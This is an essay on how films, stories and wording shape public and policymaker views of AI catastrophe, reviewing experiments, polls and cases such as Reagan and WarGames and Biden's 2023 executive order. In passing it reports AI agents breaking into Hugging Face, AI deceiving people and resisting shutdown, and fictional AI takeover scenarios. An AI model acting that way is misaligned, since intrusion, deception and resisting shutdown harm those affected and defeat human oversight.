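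Asking people to count cases rather than estimate percentages reduces the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of participants gave the second group the higher figure when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men. A journalist could likewise ask in how many of 100 AI catastrophes humanoid robots would do the killing.

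### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge a danger by its other qualities as well as its likelihood. In a 1987 article in Science, Slovic reviewed research in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Two qualities accounted for most of the differences. The first, which he called dread, combined a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, deadly results and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

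Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts mostly judged risk by yearly deaths. When asked to estimate yearly deaths, the public gave figures roughly in line with the experts', but their idea of risk also included other things, such as the possibility of a disaster.

This may be reasonable, because a technology that kills few people in most years can still cause a rare catastrophe. Past deaths are a particularly poor guide to the worst that advanced AI could do.

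Slovic's list predates modern AI, but his two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, fit the routes to catastrophe fairly well. A robot uprising would score high on dread, and an engineered pandemic would score high on both. Gradual displacement is unfamiliar, but someone who is losing influence while earning more than ever may feel no dread. On Slovic's account, the public would therefore demand less action on it, even if it were just as dangerous.

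He also argued that an accident with an unfamiliar technology alarms people because they take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but led to much stricter and more expensive regulation. People had a similar reason for alarm when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though the direct harm was small.

### Absorption in a story

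Stories can affect beliefs because readers who are absorbed in a story argue with it less. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this in four experiments published in 2000. One story was about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who felt more absorbed in it were more likely to agree with beliefs that fitted it, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In an experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers also marked fewer passages as false.

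Readers who became absorbed in a story might already have held beliefs that matched it. To test this, Green and Brock gave some of the 258 people in their last experiment instructions that made it harder to become absorbed, and those readers' beliefs shifted less towards the story's. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, so knowing that a film is invented may do little to stop it from changing viewers' beliefs.

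Science fiction could be an exception. *Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) describes earlier experiments in which David Rapp and colleagues placed the same information in realistic and fantastic stories. Readers later used this information to answer questions about the real world, but less often when the story was fantastic. Readers may find it easier to keep what they read about an unfamiliar world separate from what they know about their own.

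### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence in a 2007 essay. Screenwriters choose events that make a good story, so films are not a representative sample of what could happen. Yudkowsky observed that people who know *The Matrix* is fiction still begin discussions of AI with it, as though the only question were how far reality would differ from the film. The many futures that resemble no film then get little attention.

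He compared this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel in front of participants and then asking what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. This makes it plausible that a film could influence people who reject it. But a film is more complicated than a number, and the experiment doesn't show which features of a film would act as the anchor.

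The warning also applies to stories by people who take AI risk seriously, including Yudkowsky's own story about an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory. Such a story can suggest a route worth examining, but each step needs evidence from outside the story.

### "Killer robots" and thinking machines

Supporters of autonomous weapons have accused opponents of using the name "killer robots" to frighten the public. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". In a second pair of questions, she compared dry military language with the phrase "lethal robots".

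The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons whatever they were called, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. Carpenter also found no sign that a comic-book name made the subject seem less serious, as one reader of the blog had suspected. With 500 people in each group, though, chance could produce a difference of about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

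Carpenter and Kevin Young later reported a fuller analysis on Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half answered them afterwards, so that the films were fresh in the minds of only one group. (The respondents may have been the same as in 2013, in which case the results don't confirm each other independently.)

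Neither the "killer robots" label nor the reminder of science fiction changed opinion overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the heaviest viewers, but no one else, opposed them more strongly when the film questions came first.

People chose how much to watch, so heavy viewers may have distrusted military technology before they saw the films, or may differ from other people in age or politics. The extra effect of the reminder is better evidence, because chance decided who got it. However, researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by luck, and heavy viewers were a small part of the sample. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

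Another common complaint is that journalists describe AI as if it were a person. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles into two versions each, one with human-like language and one without. In one version, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. About half of the articles were about large language models, and the rest were about systems that recommend films or products.

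The researchers randomly assigned 718 Americans to read seven or eight pages of one version and questioned them before and after. They measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result for the other was inconclusive.

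A single article that calls a chatbot "smart" probably does little to change a reader's view of whether people can control it, though Hou and colleagues point out that years of such language might have an effect that one session doesn't.

### Watching robots and rebels

Experiments with whole films are rare because they take hours. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two comedies from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, a robot looks after an ageing jewel thief. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about a man who says he has built a time machine.

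Students who had watched the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of how humanoid robots could help old people. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large (0.97) about two weeks later. But the film had no detectable effect on whether they would use such a robot. The estimated rise was 0.16 points (95% range about −0.3 to 0.7), so a moderate effect remains possible.

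Appel and colleagues argue that the film still had an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots also felt that using them fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomised only the film. The links between clarity, principles and willingness are correlations between answers to similar questions, and students who already liked robots could have given high ratings on all of them. The students also rated their own understanding, so those who reported a clearer idea did not necessarily have a more accurate one.

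No comparable experiment appears to have used a film about killer robots. The nearest evidence comes from stories in which young people rebel against a cruel government. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 college-age people. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, and others saw nothing. All then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government are, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the averages across all three experiments.

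| Action | Saw nothing | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

In an article on Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the effects as seven to eight percentage points. These figures are movements along a scale, not increases in the share of people who supported violence, and the average participant still thought armed rebellion mostly unjustified.

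The story seems to have mattered more than the violence. In the second experiment, clips from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect. In the third, students who saw the fictional rebellion rated violent protest seven points higher than students who saw news of real protests in Thailand, but only five points higher than students who saw nothing, and the five-point difference could easily be chance. The evidence that fiction can be more powerful than news is therefore weaker than the evidence that the story had an effect overall.

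Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politics or people's belief that they could influence it. A story may change what people consider acceptable without changing what they think of the world. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also holds for AI, but if it does, a film about a machine takeover might make viewers more willing to accept drastic measures against AI companies without convincing them that a takeover is likely.

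### What students can imagine

Interviews show in more detail how people use films when they think about AI. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. They held half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what future they expected.

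Students described vivid bad futures, such as wars with robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third just named a film and expected the interviewer to know what they meant. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One told the interviewers, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had also mentioned it.

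Students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped AI would cure diseases or improve schools, but said little about how. Many described a slightly more convenient present, with dishwashing robots and voice-controlled houses. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and blame it on the shortage of hopeful stories.

Few students treated the films as forecasts. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they generally placed its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. The students could quickly picture a robot war but did not expect one. This counts against a simple version of availability, in which whatever comes to mind first also seems most likely.

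The interviews can't show that films caused the gap. The researchers didn't compare AI with another subject, and people may find disasters easier to describe than happy societies whatever the topic. The questions may also have encouraged robot plots, because they mentioned robots alongside AI and covered the next 50 to 100 years. People asked what a chatbot might do wrong next year would probably think of *The Terminator* less often.

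Experience with real AI seems to reduce the films' influence on how people judge its risks. Before ChatGPT was released, several students had used nothing more advanced than an assistant such as Siri. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and talked more about false information, jobs and unfair decisions. But the earlier and later interviews were with different students, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the change.

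Some students reacted against the films, finding the genre so negative that they became more hopeful about AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot.

### Explicit warnings

People do change their views when told directly that AI is dangerous. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants articles about severe and catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers thought AI's effect on society was worse. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the articles had changed this view than if they had not. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, and the evidence for this change was strong, though much weaker than for the first.

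The articles barely changed readers' views on blame for AI's harms or on the replacement of workers, and the result on whether people could lose control of AI was inconclusive. This part of the study also had no comparison group. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain some of the change in those answers. The result on society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times.

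A live event in March 2026 had a similar effect. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present, who took the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies develop it largely without interference.

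The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and a small shift could push the median into the next one. People who had known little about the subject changed their answers most.

| Familiarity with the subject | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
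|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents only two people who changed their minds, so it says very little about experts.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and their median answer before it began was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares, who ran the event they were evaluating, acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report a higher risk, even anonymously. The survey is reasonable evidence that an argument can change interested newcomers' estimates for an evening, but the size of the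 change can't be generalised to the public.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Many critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Some scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues said the same about stories of superintelligence, which they thought were easy to tell but didn't necessarily describe the greatest risk. The interviews didn't test whether these stories distract people.

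In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about AI catastrophe reduce concern about AI's present harms. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

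These experiments provide the strongest evidence on the question because they were large and randomized, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The results contradict the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But space on newspaper front pages and time for parliamentary debate are limited, so extinction stories could still push other subjects aside there, even if readers can worry about both.

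### Correlation, cause and time

A 2022 survey of Americans by Karim Nader and colleagues linked people's views of AI to the entertainment media they watch. Another survey that year, by Paul Brewer and colleagues, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. But heavy viewers in Carpenter and Young's study were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Both findings may hold if fans of science fiction like new technology in general but not machines that decide to kill.

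None of these links shows that the films changed anyone's mind. People who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction, or another factor, such as age, may influence both viewing and opinion. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, an American study that compared opinions in 2024 and 2025, found that people's strongest concern about AI science was unintended consequences. This concern matches growing media attention to AI's dangers, but the researchers leave open whether media exposure caused it.

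The experiments establish the direction of cause, but most ended within an hour. Of those on fiction and AI described here, only Appel and colleagues' included later questioning. Other evidence on lasting effects conflicts. In a 2007 experiment, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that false claims in a short story influenced readers more after two weeks than immediately, perhaps because readers remembered the claims but forgot their source. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the opinions that AI chatbots changed had mostly changed back within five to ten months.

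Those chatbot conversations happened once, whereas people encounter killer robots in films, jokes and headlines from childhood onwards. This repetition could maintain an effect that would otherwise fade. It would also make the effect hard to measure, because almost everyone has already seen the robots. A short reminder in a survey may change nothing because respondents already had the picture in mind.

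None of these researchers varied the picture beside a news article, or set out to test whether robot stories make people less afraid of other routes to catastrophe. A longer experiment could do both by sending randomly chosen groups the same AI news for several months, illustrated with either robots or the equipment in the story. Researchers could then ask each group to divide 100 hypothetical AI catastrophes among pathogens, cyberattacks, robots and the other routes, and ask again six months after the last article.

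## Which AI dangers the public names

Estimates of how many people fear that AI could end humanity depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and an estimated 4% chose AI. The same month, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Both results can be right, because someone who worries about AI may still think nuclear war is more likely.

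### How the format changes the answer

The table adds two British polls. In the first, Elsey and Moss (2024, *British public perception of existential risks*) asked 1,452 adults to name three likely causes of extinction in their own words. The second is an earlier YouGov poll that the paper cites for comparison.

| Format | Place and date | Chose AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name three causes, with no list | Britain, 2024 | 9% | Climate change, 58% |
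| Pick up to three from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% (AI or robots) | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Pick the single likeliest from a list | United States, 2023 | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
| Rate concern about each cause | United States, 2023 | 46% | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each |

A list reminds people of dangers they would not otherwise have thought of. Nearly all of Elsey and Moss's participants named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two from its list on average, which should have made YouGov's percentages lower. Its figures for climate change and pandemics were lower than Elsey and Moss's, but its figure for AI was almost twice as high. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it. People may also think of it unprompted but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

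Concern is highest in surveys that have people rate each danger separately, because no danger has to compete with another. YouGov first asked its American participants about human extinction in general, without mentioning any causes, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about extinction from AI, only one possible cause, and 46% were concerned. YouGov describes the higher figure for the single cause as an example of the conjunction fallacy.

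Answers also depend on whether the question sets a time limit. YouGov's American poll set none, and 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. It also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

### Naming AI unprompted

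In four surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory has used an open question to ask Americans which three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, then 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

With 300 participants, a result of 24% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is much too large to be. The trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the participants came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and they may know more about AI than other Americans.

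The Observatory calls its method rough and does not consider the 24% very meaningful on its own. Some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. Listing extinction among the top three is also weak evidence that someone thinks it likely, since a person who thinks it almost impossible might include it just to complete the list.

### Polls that list specific dangers

Most pollsters ask about AI as a whole. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked about six specific dangers. Bryson Gillette conducted the survey for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In September and October 2025, 2,000 American adults read a description of AI that could match skilled human experts, then judged whether each danger was a good reason not to develop it.

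| Danger | Called it a good reason |
|---|---|
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% |
| Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% |
| AI systems coordinating without humans | 63% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% |
| Mass unemployment | 61% |
| Systems improving themselves without permission | 59% |

The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, so most of these differences are too small to establish an order. For AI far beyond human ability, human extinction and loss of control tied for first at 66%. Another 23% called possible extinction a bad reason not to build such AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread the double negative.

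People who knew more about what AI can already do were more worried. Among those with high scores on a knowledge test, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance, because the test partly measured awareness of the dangers. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being switched off.

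Only two of these dangers roughly match categories in the Delphi study of 272 experts. Those experts judged concentration of power more severe than inequality and unemployment without new safety measures, but gave both the same chance of causing a catastrophe if practical measures were in place. The public's near-tie between power and jobs is therefore fairly close to the experts' view.

Participants in the Bryson Gillette survey chose from a list of dangers that left out biological weapons, cyberattacks and false information, all of which the Delphi experts took seriously. The survey results therefore can't be used to compare public fear of engineered pathogens with fear of automated weapons.

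Job worries rank high whenever pollsters include them. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one participant, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, who brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it, but whose own greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

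People also see less danger to themselves than to others. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 49% rated AI as highly risky for society, 35% for the average American, and 24% for themselves. Fewer people, 40%, rated generative AI, such as ChatGPT, as highly risky for society. The term "AI" may bring to mind something more dangerous than a chatbot, but the researchers had just described it to participants with examples that included military programs and self-driving cars. The labels on the two answer scales also differed slightly.

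### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

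This result isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 46% in 2023, because YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end of the human race", a much stronger claim than that it could threaten survival. Part of the difference may be a real rise in concern, but we can't tell how much from two different questions.

Questions that pollsters repeated in the same words changed much less.

| Question | Before | September 2026 |
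|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% |

The first question shows no rise. Most of the change had come earlier, since only 44% expected more harm than good in 2025, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. The second result was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the three-point difference could be chance if August's sample was about the size of September's, which had 1,277 people. The August poll also came after the break-in, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the break-in's effect.

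Both questions are about AI's overall effect, and the summer's events might have changed people's views on loss of control without changing their answers to these questions. To measure such a change, pollsters would need to have asked about loss of control before July, in the same words as in later polls.

People who believe AI could be deadly do not necessarily make it a political priority. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a September poll by Politico in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The word "terrified" in the headline goes further than that finding. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters just before the summer. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important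 issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not list it.

### Experts and the public on 71 scenarios

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), published in AI & Society in 2026, is the most detailed comparison of public and expert opinion. In it, 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rated 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 (very unlikely, or very low risk or benefit) to +100. The table gives the average ratings for some of the statements closest to the routes to catastrophe, with the experts' first and the public's second.

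| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −61 / −30 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 |
| determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 | 1 / −23 |
| is influenced by an elite | 52 / 28 | 57 / 45 | −17 / −21 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 |
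| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 |

Compared with the public, the experts generally expected AI to do more within ten years but thought it much less likely to escape control or turn on people. They rated loss of control 42 points lower than the public did. They were more likely to expect harm from people using AI, whether criminals, armies or a powerful elite, and much more likely to expect AI to favour certain groups of people (67 against the public's 13).

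On average, the public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, but the experts rated the risks of criminal misuse, warfare and elite influence higher. The largest disagreements about benefit were often over ordinary uses. For AI that decides on medical treatments, for example, the experts' average benefit rating was 55 and the public's was 6.

Both groups rated AI that "supervises our private life" a higher risk than AI that destroys humanity. Hardly anyone can think surveillance is worse than extinction, so the ratings do not measure how bad each outcome would be. Participants probably took likelihood into account, or reacted more strongly to a danger they could imagine affecting them soon.

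The expert group was also small, and most of its members worked in Germany or the Netherlands. They were academics who study AI, whereas the Delphi participants specialised in AI risks and considered all of those risks potentially catastrophic. Experts can therefore seem calm or alarmed depending on which ones a researcher invites.

### Do people put robots first?

On the available evidence, people rank nuclear war, climate change and pandemics above AI as causes of extinction. When they consider AI alone, they tend to fear people misusing it more than AI acting by itself. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order that month. Germans also thought criminal misuse was much more likely than a loss of control.

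However, the extinction polls can't show whether participants pictured a robot like the Terminator or a rogue program on a server. The Existential Risk Observatory and Elsey and Moss both counted "robots" as AI, and YouGov's British list combined the two.

These polls also mix the source of a catastrophe with its means. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot to make a virus might answer "bioterrorism" or "a pandemic", and the researchers would not count that as naming AI. People therefore name AI in response to open questions mostly when they imagine it killing people directly, as it usually does in films. The share who fear that AI will contribute to a catastrophe could be higher than 24%.

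A poll also can't show where a belief came from. In the German study, the researchers attribute some of the public's pessimism to simplified stories and media portrayals, but they acknowledge that they did not investigate the reasons for participants' ratings. The public's higher estimate for loss of control would be expected if films had influenced people, but also if people had listened to warnings from the heads of AI companies. A quarter of Elsey and Moss's participants named asteroids or other cosmic events, far more than named AI. Asteroids appear in disaster films, but children also learn at school that one probably wiped out the dinosaurs.

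Researchers have rarely designed studies that could separate such causes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12% on survey experiments, in which researchers vary what participants see. Hardly any asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks.

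The Observatory could partly answer the question by counting "robots" separately from "AI" in the existing answers to each of its four surveys. If people first got the idea from films and later from chatbots, the share of those answers that mention robots should have fallen since December 2022.

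## How fiction and imagery reach policymakers

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if it reaches someone with the power to act. Three American presidents watched or read fiction about a technological danger not long before their governments acted on it, and a vice-president has read a scenario about AI. Showing that the fiction caused the action requires evidence that the official took it seriously, that a decision followed, and, hardest to establish, that the government would not have done much the same anyway.

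| Work | Who saw or read it | What followed | Evidence that it was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* (1983) | Ronald Reagan | Computer-security directive, 1984 | Fair: he asked a question that prompted a review, but officials had other reasons to act |
| *The Cobra Event* (1997) | Bill Clinton | Request for $300 million against chemical and biological attack, 1998 | Fair for his urgency, weak for the policy itself |
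| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) | Joe Biden | Executive order on AI, 2023 | Weak: he was already concerned |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | JD Vance | No known decision | None |

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager with a home computer breaks into a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think," according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018).

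In an extract from his book *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos, studies and meetings. They ended 15 months later in National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), partly supports Kaplan. The CIA's cover note records that a working group first met on 29 August 1983, 12 weeks after the screening, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and that the National Security Agency had already prepared a draft. According to the note, the new version significantly changed the directive's scope by covering computers. One would expect this change if Reagan's question had mattered.

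But the officials also had a technical reason to make this change. The White House's final directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), explains that the distinction between telecommunications and computer systems was disappearing. The officials also had a different threat in mind from the one in the film. *Reagan Names Group To Stop Information Leaks* (1984), published in The Harvard Crimson that October, reported that Reagan had set up a Cabinet-level group because the Soviet Union and other countries were eavesdropping on sensitive information, including details of the space shuttle. The article does not name the directive, but the date and description fit.

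By prompting Reagan's question, the film therefore probably sped up a revision that officials had other reasons to make, and may have widened it. Without the question, the government would probably still have acted to protect its computers.

New America reports that members of Congress also watched clips of the film at hearings on computer crime, and that the resulting law later developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But they also had a real case to consider. In 1983 the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them testified to Congress that September.

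### *The Cobra Event* and biological terrorism

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, a scientist tests an engineered virus on people in New York and Washington. *Germs*, Crowley's review of a book about biological weapons, recounts that a molecular biologist at a retreat in 1997 urged Clinton to read the novel. Clinton recommended it to friends and officials, including Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House. Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse* quotes a passage from the book Crowley reviewed, in which Clinton takes John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, into the Oval Office to ask whether the novel's plot is plausible.

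The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) records that Clinton discussed biological warfare with scientists and senior officials on 10 April 1998. His administration then requested $300 million to begin stockpiling antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train local authorities to deal with chemical or biological attacks.

 As MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained, this was a lot of money to spend in response to a thriller.

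Virologists doubted the plot, in which a virus combines features of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus. C. J. Peters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told MIT Technology Review there was "no way in hell it would work". The article also argued that the money would do more good against familiar diseases. Tuberculosis killed about 3 million people in 1997, while Peters guessed that Ebola and similar viruses killed around 6,000 a year. This is a reasonable objection to spending on an imaginary virus, but vaccine research and trained local authorities also help in natural outbreaks.

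Clinton's government was working on the problem before the novel came out. A June 1995 directive set out what each federal agency should do after a biological attack, according to Middlebury College's *Change in Public Health Perceptions*. The Los Angeles Times (2000) called Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 gas attack on the Tokyo subway the most powerful catalyst for American policy. In The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton quoted his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, as saying that nobody around them had thought about the subject when Clinton first raised it six years earlier. That would have been about four years before Clinton read the book, though both men had an interest in remembering him as foresighted.

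The spending plan did not follow the plot closely either. A virus causes the disease in the novel, so the stockpiled antibiotics would not have stopped it. They made more sense against anthrax, which Aum Shinrikyo had tried to use. The novel seems to have made Clinton more anxious to act, but officials and scientists decided what to do.

Some of those officials had also influenced the novel. According to the passage Liptak quotes, Preston thanked more than 100 experts, including members of Clinton's administration. The *WarGames* screenwriters had likewise consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned about insecure military computers since 1967. In both cases, a president learned from fiction about a concern that specialists already had. The fiction also added details to improve the story, and the president had to ask someone else which parts were true.

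### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order

Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film opens with a rogue AI called the Entity sinking a submarine and killing its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president had not been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

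The rest of the article suggests that the film did not inspire the order, though Reed's remark is often repeated as evidence that it did. Biden's Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden had met civil society groups in San Francisco in June, a month before the film opened. Staff had shown him fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien link these experiences to the order's guidance on labelling material made by AI.

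The Entity also imitates a character's voice, so the film may have reinforced that concern. But the order went well beyond the plot. It required developers to report on powerful models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. It also led to the 2024 rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a subject the film doesn't touch. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

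### A scenario on the vice-president's reading list

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. In it, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe month by month how AI systems might take over AI research. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race ahead, and a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens, then uses drones to hunt down survivors. These weapons are closer to those in RAND's study than to those in *The Terminator*.

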